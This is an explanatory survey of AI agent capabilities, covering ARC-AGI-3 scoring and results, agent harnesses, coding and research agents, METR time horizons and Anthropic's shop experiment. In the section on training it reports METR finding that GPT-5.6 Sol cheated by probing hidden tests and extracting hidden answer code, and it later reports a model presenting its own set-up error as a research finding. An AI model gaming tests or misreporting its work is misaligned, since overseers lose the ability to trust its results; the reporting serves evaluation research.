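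*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the rules that a player has to discover in the game ls20. The player moves with four arrow keys. On the first level, one object changes the shape of a key, and the exit door works only when the key has the right shape. The second level adds pellets that refill a limited supply of moves. On the third, the key's colour matters too. The only feedback is that the next level begins, or that the same level restarts when the moves run out.

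Other games have quite different rules. In ft09, small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it, according to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026).

### Counting actions

To find out how people do, the Foundation paid members of the public to play games they had never seen. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by players who completed it.

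If *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the AI took, the paper gives the score for a completed level as

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The overall score is the average over all games. Only actions that affect the game are counted, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

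The printed formula would let a very fast player score 132% on a level, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the maximum at 115%. *OPINE-World* (2026) confirms that the official scorecards apply the limit after squaring. The difference affects only levels where the AI is faster than the baseline.

For example, in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions and then got no further. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives its score for the game as 2.04%, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions for that level. The level score was (28 / 37)², or about 0.57. The game's seven levels are weighted from 1 to 7, for a total weight of 28, so the game score was 0.57 / 28, or about 2%. If the model had tried everything until something worked and needed 280 actions, it would have scored only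 0.01 on the level and 0.04% on the game.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is higher than the average person's. The figures for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) completed the whole game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

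In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum commenter accused the designers of choosing a measure that guaranteed high human scores and low AI scores. The objection is partly valid for the early headline that people could solve 100% of the games while AI solved less than 1%, because a game counted toward the human figure if people solved it twice. But the same choice makes a high AI score more impressive, because the AI has to match people who succeeded.

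### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

The Foundation divided the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 Public games, which are easier than the rest. The Foundation uses 55 Semi-Private games to test commercial models and keeps 55 Fully Private games for its annual competition. The private games share few mechanics with the public ones, so they better test whether a system can learn something unfamiliar.

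| 2026 | Model | Test set | Reasoning kept between steps? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-Private | No | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-Private | No | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | No | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Yes | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-Private | No | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-Private | Yes | 99.9% |

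In the paper's launch results, the four leading models all scored below 1%, with Opus 4.6 the highest. The Decoder reported slightly different figures in March, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.37%, because the Foundation then used the second-best human player as its baseline. It switched to the median player in April.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when Astra could keep its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the Foundation, which had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

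The Foundation published the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had by then scored 100% with its reasoning kept and 70.3% without. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with its reasoning kept and 49.8% without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score under the standard conditions, at 81.2%.

Competition entries had to run without internet access on limited hardware, so teams could not use these commercial models. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with a score of 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for that track remains unclaimed.

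### Forgetting after every move

A harness is the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. The Foundation's standard harness is deliberately simple, so that every company's model plays under the same conditions. A model can carry forward notes it writes in its replies, but not the private reasoning it did before replying.

OpenAI examined how this affected GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the harness discarded the model's reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most 42 past grids. In a long level, it would lose the results of its first experiments before finishing the level.

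OpenAI then kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. In compaction, the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. These two changes raised the score on the Public set from 13.3% to 38.3%. They also cut the text the model produced to a sixth, because it no longer had to work everything out again at every step.

ARC Prize later tested Astra both ways on the Semi-Private set at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

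| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Better memory made far more difference than extra thinking. Raising the effort from low to max added 45 percentage points in the standard harness, but less than one with better memory. The bottom row is the most surprising, because if the model did no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to keep, and most of the gain must have come from handling the conversation better.

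Memory is only part of the explanation, though, because a model also has to draw the right conclusions from what it remembers. In the standard harness, the best score on the Semi-Private set rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, mostly because the model was better. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory in OpenAI's test and still scored only 38.3% on the easier Public set.

### Right observations, wrong rules

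The models of spring 2026 often drew the wrong conclusions. ARC Prize studied 160 replays of Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that the most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player copies a target picture by turning and dipping a bucket. By its sixth move, Opus had noted that one key turned the bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined the two into a plan.

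The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and ball, and used its moves accordingly. In ka59, Opus wrongly treated clicking as a way to teleport its piece. The first level was forgiving enough for it to win anyway, and the win seemed to confirm its interpretation. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

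A quick way to avoid such mistakes is to test each guess before relying on it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that starts a level with a list of guesses and a one-move test for each. In one case, the agent was 80% confident that a blue and orange square was the player's piece. The test was to press an arrow key once and see whether the square moved one tile.

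Suppose the human baseline is 28 actions, and an agent that acts on a wrong guess wastes ten actions before it notices. If the guess is 80% likely to be right, acting on it at once gives an expected score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (28 / 38)², or about 0.91. Testing the guess first takes one extra action but avoids the mistake, which gives a score of (28 / 29)², or about 0.93. With these numbers, testing is better whenever the chance of being wrong is above about 15%. Opus could have used such a test in ka59.

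### Writing the rules as a program

Once an agent has worked out some rules, it needs to store them in a form it can use for planning. Astra did this in the standard harness with very short notes. In one game with coloured mechanisms that change length, it wrote a complete three-step plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1".

When Astra could also run code, it built a small simulator of each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules for combat and the patrols' movements. Another program compared the simulator's predictions with what happened on the screen. An agent with such a simulator can search for a winning sequence without using any actions in the game, much as a chess engine does, although the agent must first write the model itself.

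In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built their harness around having the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against the moves so far and use it to plan. The harness reached 99% on the Public set with two Claude models, though the team reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result.

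Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether the program is necessary. He compared four versions of an agent on the Public games:

- The first kept its theory of the game as text.
- The second also had to maintain a working program of the rules.
- The third had regular prompts to simplify the program.
- The fourth also had tools for checking the program by replaying every recorded move, with instructions to make it reproduce each recorded grid exactly.

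All four versions could write and run code for other purposes. The fourth performed best with both main models tested, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but sometimes only narrowly, and it used far more computation. Requiring a program without the checks didn't always help, as the text version did better than the second version with GPT-5.5. An unchecked program can contain errors that lead to bad plans, and maintaining it takes effort.

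At its highest setting, the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol completed every Public level even with the text version, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A program was therefore useful but not essential for a strong model. The result covers only the Public games, which were released before the model, so its training data may have included some information about them.

A program that passes every check can still be wrong about situations that have not come up yet, so it helps to keep the evidence as well as the conclusions. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a harness that gives the agent a complete log of what it saw and did, which it can search with code. The agent scored 18 percentage points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the log than without it, while extra tools for writing notes added little. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the competition's paper track with the searchable-log approach.

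The Foundation is wary of giving harnesses too much credit, because their designers may build in their own understanding of the games. Researchers developed one harness on three games and tested it on others. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but left it at 0% on another, bp35.

### Learning that stays in the files

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that combines several of these methods. It uses a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that runs on a single graphics processor. The agent tests its theories with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts to files, which remain available when the conversation becomes too long for the model to hold.

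The model is never trained on the test games, and the system has no separately trained policy for exploring. During a game, it learns only through the text in the model's context and its files. The best version scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which ranked entries during the contest. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. Training beforehand was also optional, since only one of the two entries chosen for each track used weights trained by reinforcement learning.

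This is real learning during use, and it is quick because a rule the agent writes down takes effect on its next move. But it lasts only as long as the agent's files. In Rodionov's experiment, every game began with an empty workspace, so after 24 games the agent was no better prepared for the 25th. A person would probably have picked up some useful habits by then.

### Dreamer's imagined practice

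The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learn in almost the opposite way. They start with no knowledge of language or of other games, and everything they learn goes into their weights. DreamerV3 repeats four steps:

- Play the game and record what happens.
- Train a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts the next list and the reward for any action.
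- Start from recorded situations and let the policy act inside the world model for a short stretch, with a value function estimating the reward after that.
- Adjust the policy towards actions that led to more predicted reward than expected.

Dreamer learns a model of the game and trains mostly in games simulated with that model, which require only computing time. MuZero also learns its own model, but it uses the model to search before choosing each move, whereas a trained Dreamer policy acts immediately. Rudakov and colleagues note that Dreamer agents have mastered over 150 tasks, from Atari games to Minecraft, with a single configuration.

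Minecraft is a hard test because finding a diamond requires a long chain of steps, from collecting wood to making an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without recordings of human play. It trained for 100 million game steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at normal speed. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from roughly 2,500 hours of recorded human play and did all its trial and error inside its world model rather than in the real game.

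Other methods need less experience. EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, exceeded the average human score on a set of Atari games after two hours of play on each, or 100,000 training samples. That is still about 3,500 times the 28 actions a typical successful player needed for the first level of ka59. Such a method would also have very little to learn from in ARC-AGI-3, because the only reward comes from completing a level, there are no more than about ten levels, and each adds new rules.

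The comparison is unfair to Dreamer in one respect, because the language model has already learned an enormous amount. Its training text includes descriptions of mazes, keys, mirrors and thousands of other games, while Dreamer has to learn from pixels even that objects exist. Dreamer's slow practice also produces a policy fast enough to play in real time, which a language-model agent lacks. Astra can think for minutes between moves in ARC-AGI-3, but a Minecraft player who did so near a monster would soon be killed.

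### How general is this exploration?

There is a good case that AI systems can now explore unfamiliar settings in general. Astra had not seen the Semi-Private games, received no instructions and needed fewer actions than most successful human players. It achieved a near-perfect score using memory features that OpenAI designed for ordinary use, so nobody had built in strategies for these games. A system that could only recall familiar solutions would have failed, as the spring models did when they mistook ls20 for Breakout.

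ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", with deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals.

Determinism makes exploration much easier. If pressing a key moves a piece once, it will do so every time in the same situation, so one test is enough. In Ginkgo's laboratory, by contrast, identical mixtures gave different results. Rudakov and colleagues' program relied on determinism to explore without learning anything. It mapped every situation it had reached and headed for the nearest action it had not tried. In eight-hour runs, it solved 30 of the 52 levels in an early version of the benchmark, though it needed far more actions than a person would. The same method would fail completely if actions had random results.

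Mistakes also do little harm, because the player can restart a level and, in some games, undo a move. The worst result of a bad experiment is a lower score, whereas a Mars rover that slides down a slope cannot start again. The games are also short, with successful human attempts taking a median of about eight minutes.

Goal-setting has a narrow meaning here too. A designer chose each level's win condition, and the game advances as soon as the player meets it. An agent has the difficult task of guessing that condition, but it never has to decide which of several goals is worth pursuing or judge for itself whether it has succeeded. A-Lab, by contrast, had to judge its own products, and chemists disputed its conclusions.

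Astra's score may also partly reflect practice at this kind of puzzle. The Foundation believes that earlier versions of its benchmark lost some of their value because companies trained models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model used the benchmark's usual numbering of colours without being told it. The public games of ARC-AGI-3 had been available for about six months when Astra appeared, so OpenAI could have trained it on imitations of them. ARC Prize reports no sign that OpenAI did this, and the private games differ a good deal from the public ones.

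The evidence better supports the narrower reading that the best models can work out the rules and goals of small, predictable worlds about as efficiently as capable people, which no AI system could do at the start of 2026. Separate tests are needed to show whether this ability extends to settings with chance, hidden information and lasting consequences. NetHack, a long dungeon game with random maps and permanent death, has all three. In July 2026, the PRO-LONG harness scored 25.7% on it in its best single run, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published attempt.

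## Language-model agents that do software and research work

A language model working on software can try something, see the result within seconds and undo it. It can also usually check whether it has succeeded, because programmers write automated tests for their programs. These agents therefore do more real work in software than in any other field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000.

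### From bug report to finished change

Suppose a clinic's booking website shows every summer appointment an hour early, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix it. The harness sends the model this request and a list of tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. The model replies with a command, the harness carries it out and returns the output, and the cycle repeats. A run might go like this:

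- Reproduce: the agent finds the function that displays times, sees that it ignores summer time, and writes a test with an appointment in July. The test fails, which confirms the fault.
- Plan: it writes a short list of steps, namely to correct the function, run all the tests and look for related faults.
- Edit: it rewrites the function to follow the clinic's time zone.
- Test: 138 of the 140 tests pass. The error messages show that reminder emails now give times an hour late.
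- Revise: the agent opens the email code and discovers that somebody had been adding an hour there to make up for the original fault. It removes the extra hour.
- Delegate: it starts a second agent, with an empty conversation, to search the rest of the program for similar workarounds. The second agent finds one in the calendar export, which no test covers.
- Stop: the first agent corrects the export, adds a test for it, sees all 141 tests pass and summarises the changes for the programmer.

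The model plans in the text it writes, without a separate program that searches thousands of possible continuations as a chess engine does. The agent often has little need to predict what an edit will do, because it can run the program and see. Opening files and reproducing the fault count as exploration because the agent does them to gain information. These steps require few resources, and programmers' tools can restore any earlier version of the code. The harness handles the mechanical part of execution, while the model decides how to recover from errors.

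The agent evaluates its work mainly with the tests, but these would have passed even if the calendar export had stayed wrong, so the agent had to judge for itself that the job was unfinished. As in the puzzle games, it keeps what it learned about the clinic's code only as long as its conversation and notes last.

### Training on tasks that can be checked

A model trained only to predict text has learned what good code looks like but is poor at finishing a long job. Developers use reinforcement learning to train it to finish such jobs. They can take a real bug with a known fix, restore the code to its state before the fix, and have the model try to fix the bug many times. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.

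The largest companies don't publish their exact methods. A well-known one, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares several attempts at the same task. In simplified form,

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the group

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. The successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25, so training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need many tasks that the model can do some of the time.

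This method gives every step in an attempt the same credit, including the useless ones, and relies on comparing enough attempts for the useless steps to average out. The robot model π\*0.6 instead used a value network to estimate which stretches of movement had helped.

Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Even in coding, a model can pass the tests without doing what people want. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted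 hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

### Measuring agents by human working time

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert takes on tasks that an agent should complete with a given probability. It does not measure how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

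To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the fraction is ½. To find the 80% horizon, METR reads off the task length at which the curve reaches 80%.

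The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points give a *k* of about 0.585, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 9 h 38 min | 40% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% |
| 2 h 24 min | 60% |
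| 1 h 12 min | 69% |
| 27 min | 80% |

The curve is shallow, so requiring slightly higher reliability makes the horizon much shorter. Extending the curve to 99% reliability would give a horizon of about seven seconds, which is meaningless in practice. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

An agent's chance of success can differ greatly between tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

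### From under two hours to a working week

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Growth then sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

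On 20 November METR published results from an extended set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is fairly consistent with the increase from 110 minutes for o3 to 40 hours for Astra some 17 months later, which is about 4.4 doublings at just under four months each.

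The working week is presumably Astra's 50% horizon. If its success rate falls as gradually with task length as Opus 4.5's, its 80% horizon is a little under four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates from models' scores on other benchmarks, and its ratios imply an 80% horizon of about nine hours for comparable models. The 80% figure is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of two.

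### How far to trust the horizon

Several other uncertainties affect these numbers. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in the human times could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% was possible. Most of the human times in the extended suite are also estimates. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the earlier suite, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%.

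How cheating is counted can change the estimated time horizon more than any of these factors. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

The same proportional increase in human time can also mean different increases in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The pace of AI progress can thus change even when the doubling time stays steady.

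Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a score that a program can calculate. The people METR timed were new to the projects, so an employee who knew the code would often have been faster. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

### What happens to work that researchers hand over

OpenAI estimates from its own records of real work that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

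The difference makes sense because a training run produces a steady stream of measurements, and a fault often shows up as a sudden change in one of them. But serving code has to be correct and fast across a large, changing system, and an agent may need to know things about it that nobody has written down.

Longer tasks still involved people more often. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had required human intervention.

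Whether a 46% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the researcher starts from scratch if the attempt has failed. With the agent, the researcher spends an average of 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes, instead of 180. If checking took more than 83 minutes, it would be quicker not to use the agent. At a 25% success rate, the limit would be 45 minutes.

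These figures are far below METR's. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's newest 50% horizon is about 40 hours. For 80% success, Naam estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

Part of this gap arises because METR timed outsiders, so the same job counts as a longer task in its suite than it would at OpenAI. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and critics of Naam's comparison have objected that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. The improvement from March to October might understate progress if researchers assigned harder work as the agents improved. But a gap of more than tenfold is too large to dismiss, and METR's own finding about tidy tasks also supports it.

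### Sixty-five per cent of a report

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two newer ones named in the title, and none reached the employee standard.

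The models tend to miss the harder criteria, so a score of 65% overstates how much of the job is done. Every output would have needed revision.

In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code worked, and no automatic test would have caught the error. A person would have had to find the result suspicious and check whether the set-up had caused it.

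The models did better on coding and data analysis. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Mathematical proofs have the strictest verifier of any work in this section. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under the direction of one researcher.

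The agents had an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to work from, which Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor. That proof relies on a large body of other mathematics and leaves many steps for experts to fill in. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had begun a five-year project in 2024 to formalise only part of it.

A formal proof is easy to divide among many agents because it consists of smaller results, called lemmas, each with a precise statement. Once a lemma's statement is fixed, one agent can work on proving it while another uses it in the next part of the argument. If the statement is wrong, the agents will find that they can't prove the lemma or can't use it, and they can then revise the statement and whatever depends on it.

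The checker makes a large team practical. If each of a proof's 1,000 lemmas had a 1% chance of containing a mistake that its author missed, then without a checker the chance that the whole proof is sound would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. With a checker, the agents learn of each mistake at once and correct it.

The checker also lets the person in charge trust the result without reading every line. A person must still check that the final statement correctly expresses the intended theorem. This is easy for Fermat's theorem, because its statement involves only whole numbers and fits on one line. A mistaken definition elsewhere in the proof could waste the agents' time, but it couldn't lead the checker to accept a false final statement. The researcher could therefore spend more time directing the work. A team writing a business plan would have no equivalent of the checker, so somebody would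 have to read and judge what every agent produced.

### Improving programs by evolution

With a reliable verifier, a system can also make progress from mostly bad ideas. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve programs step by step. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. People first supply a program, mark the parts that may change and write a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

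- Choose an earlier version from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
- Ask a language model to propose changes to it.
- Run the new version and score it.
- Store promising versions, with their scores, for later rounds.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest-scoring ones, because a program with a middling score may contain an idea that becomes useful after further changes.

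AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The school method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. The verifier can confirm such a method exactly, so it doesn't matter how many proposals failed before it.

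On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule's score came from simulations of past workloads, which closely approximated real use, and engineers could compare the score with real use.

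AlphaEvolve explores only in the computing sense, by searching widely for solutions to a given problem. It doesn't switch to more interesting problems, and it can't start without a scoring function. For many problems, writing that function is a large part of the work.

### Choosing between research proposals

Scientists have to choose which experiments to spend months on before they know the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models make this kind of choice, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

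Even 60% is weak evidence of judgement. It is about 55 correct answers out of 92, which random guessing would match or beat about 4% of the time. Since this was the best score among several models, the chance that luck produced it is higher than that. In a rerun by Sarah Wang in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, a score somewhat below 50% could also be luck, but the rerun provides no evidence that research taste has improved along with coding skill.

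The test's labels record what experts thought of the proposals, not how the research turned out, and experts can misjudge which research will succeed. The 77% figure for people also suggests that a fair number of the choices are close.

METR has found similar weaknesses on other tasks. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no earlier public model could, but METR (2026) saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in a more open-ended research task.

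METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it's hard to tell how fast the models are improving.

### When alignment research has a score

The same kind of agent can do well at research when someone else has chosen the problem and the measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

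This is consistent with the result from *TASTE*. An agent that can only read two proposals, and picks the better one 60% of the time, will often choose wrongly. If it can try both and measure the results, it hardly needs to judge them in advance. The faults that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues chose were measurable and the models were small, so the agents could test ideas with relatively little compute and discard the ones that failed.

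As in the automated laboratories, trial and error becomes less attractive as experiments get slower and more expensive. A good score can also be misleading, because a model might stop flattering users only in the situations the test covers, and methods that work on small models may not work on large ones. To detect either problem, a researcher would have to doubt the measure, which Astra failed to do in Epoch's pilot experiment.

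### Running a shop

Running a small business involves many of these difficulties. Profit is a clear measure, but it arrives late, and customers have their own interests. To explore this, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop for staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The agent found suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people stocked the shelves.

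According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the first version of its shopkeeping agent lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Each mistake was small and easy to spot, but the agent didn't reliably learn from them. After a customer pointed out that nearly all its buyers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

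The second version, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, including customer records and the purchase cost of each item. It mostly stopped losing money from week to week. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, with less success. When the shopkeeper asked for permission to treat a customer leniently, the manager approved about eight times as often as it refused. The manager was a poor check on the shopkeeper because both agents ran on the same kind of model and were probably both inclined to please people. In the proof of Fermat's theorem, by contrast, the checker applied fixed rules regardless of what any agent argued.

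Customers kept finding weaknesses. One customer proposed a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, and both agents supported the idea until somebody pointed out that American law has banned onion futures trading since 1958.

Current models are much stronger than the ones in that shop, and users give them larger assignments. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. Mollick called the model "jagged AGI". Judging how well an agent runs a business would take at least several months of accounts and a record of how often people corrected it. By then, its developer would probably have replaced the model.

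## How far the abilities have been combined

A chess engine plans much further ahead than a household robot but does not handle physical objects, and an automated laboratory explores far more than either. Each row of the table is based on the strongest examples of one kind of system, so a single machine may lack some of the abilities in its row.

| System | Planning | Evaluation | Exploration | Execution | Learning in use | Source of model and score | Time without help | Range of tasks |
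|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | Deep search | Learned value function | None during play | Trivial | None | People, through the rules | A whole game | One game |
| Telescope schedulers | Next target, or weeks ahead | Weighted formula | None | Good | None | People | A night | One survey |
| Spacecraft and rovers | Routes and activities | Path scores, safety checks | Left to engineers | Good, with some fault repair | None | People | About a day | One mission |
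| Driverless cars | Paths, several times a second | Learned, plus a safety check | Only in simulation | Good, except in rare situations | None in the car | Learned model, people's maps and rules | Whole rides | Driving in mapped areas |
| Household and factory robots | Next subtask | Mostly people | Very little | About 60–90% success | Early trials | Recordings, people's judgements | Up to 13 hours | Many chores |
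| Automated laboratories | Next batch | Instruments, sometimes misread | Main purpose | Robots, with staff | From every result | Model from results, score from people | About a day | One research question |
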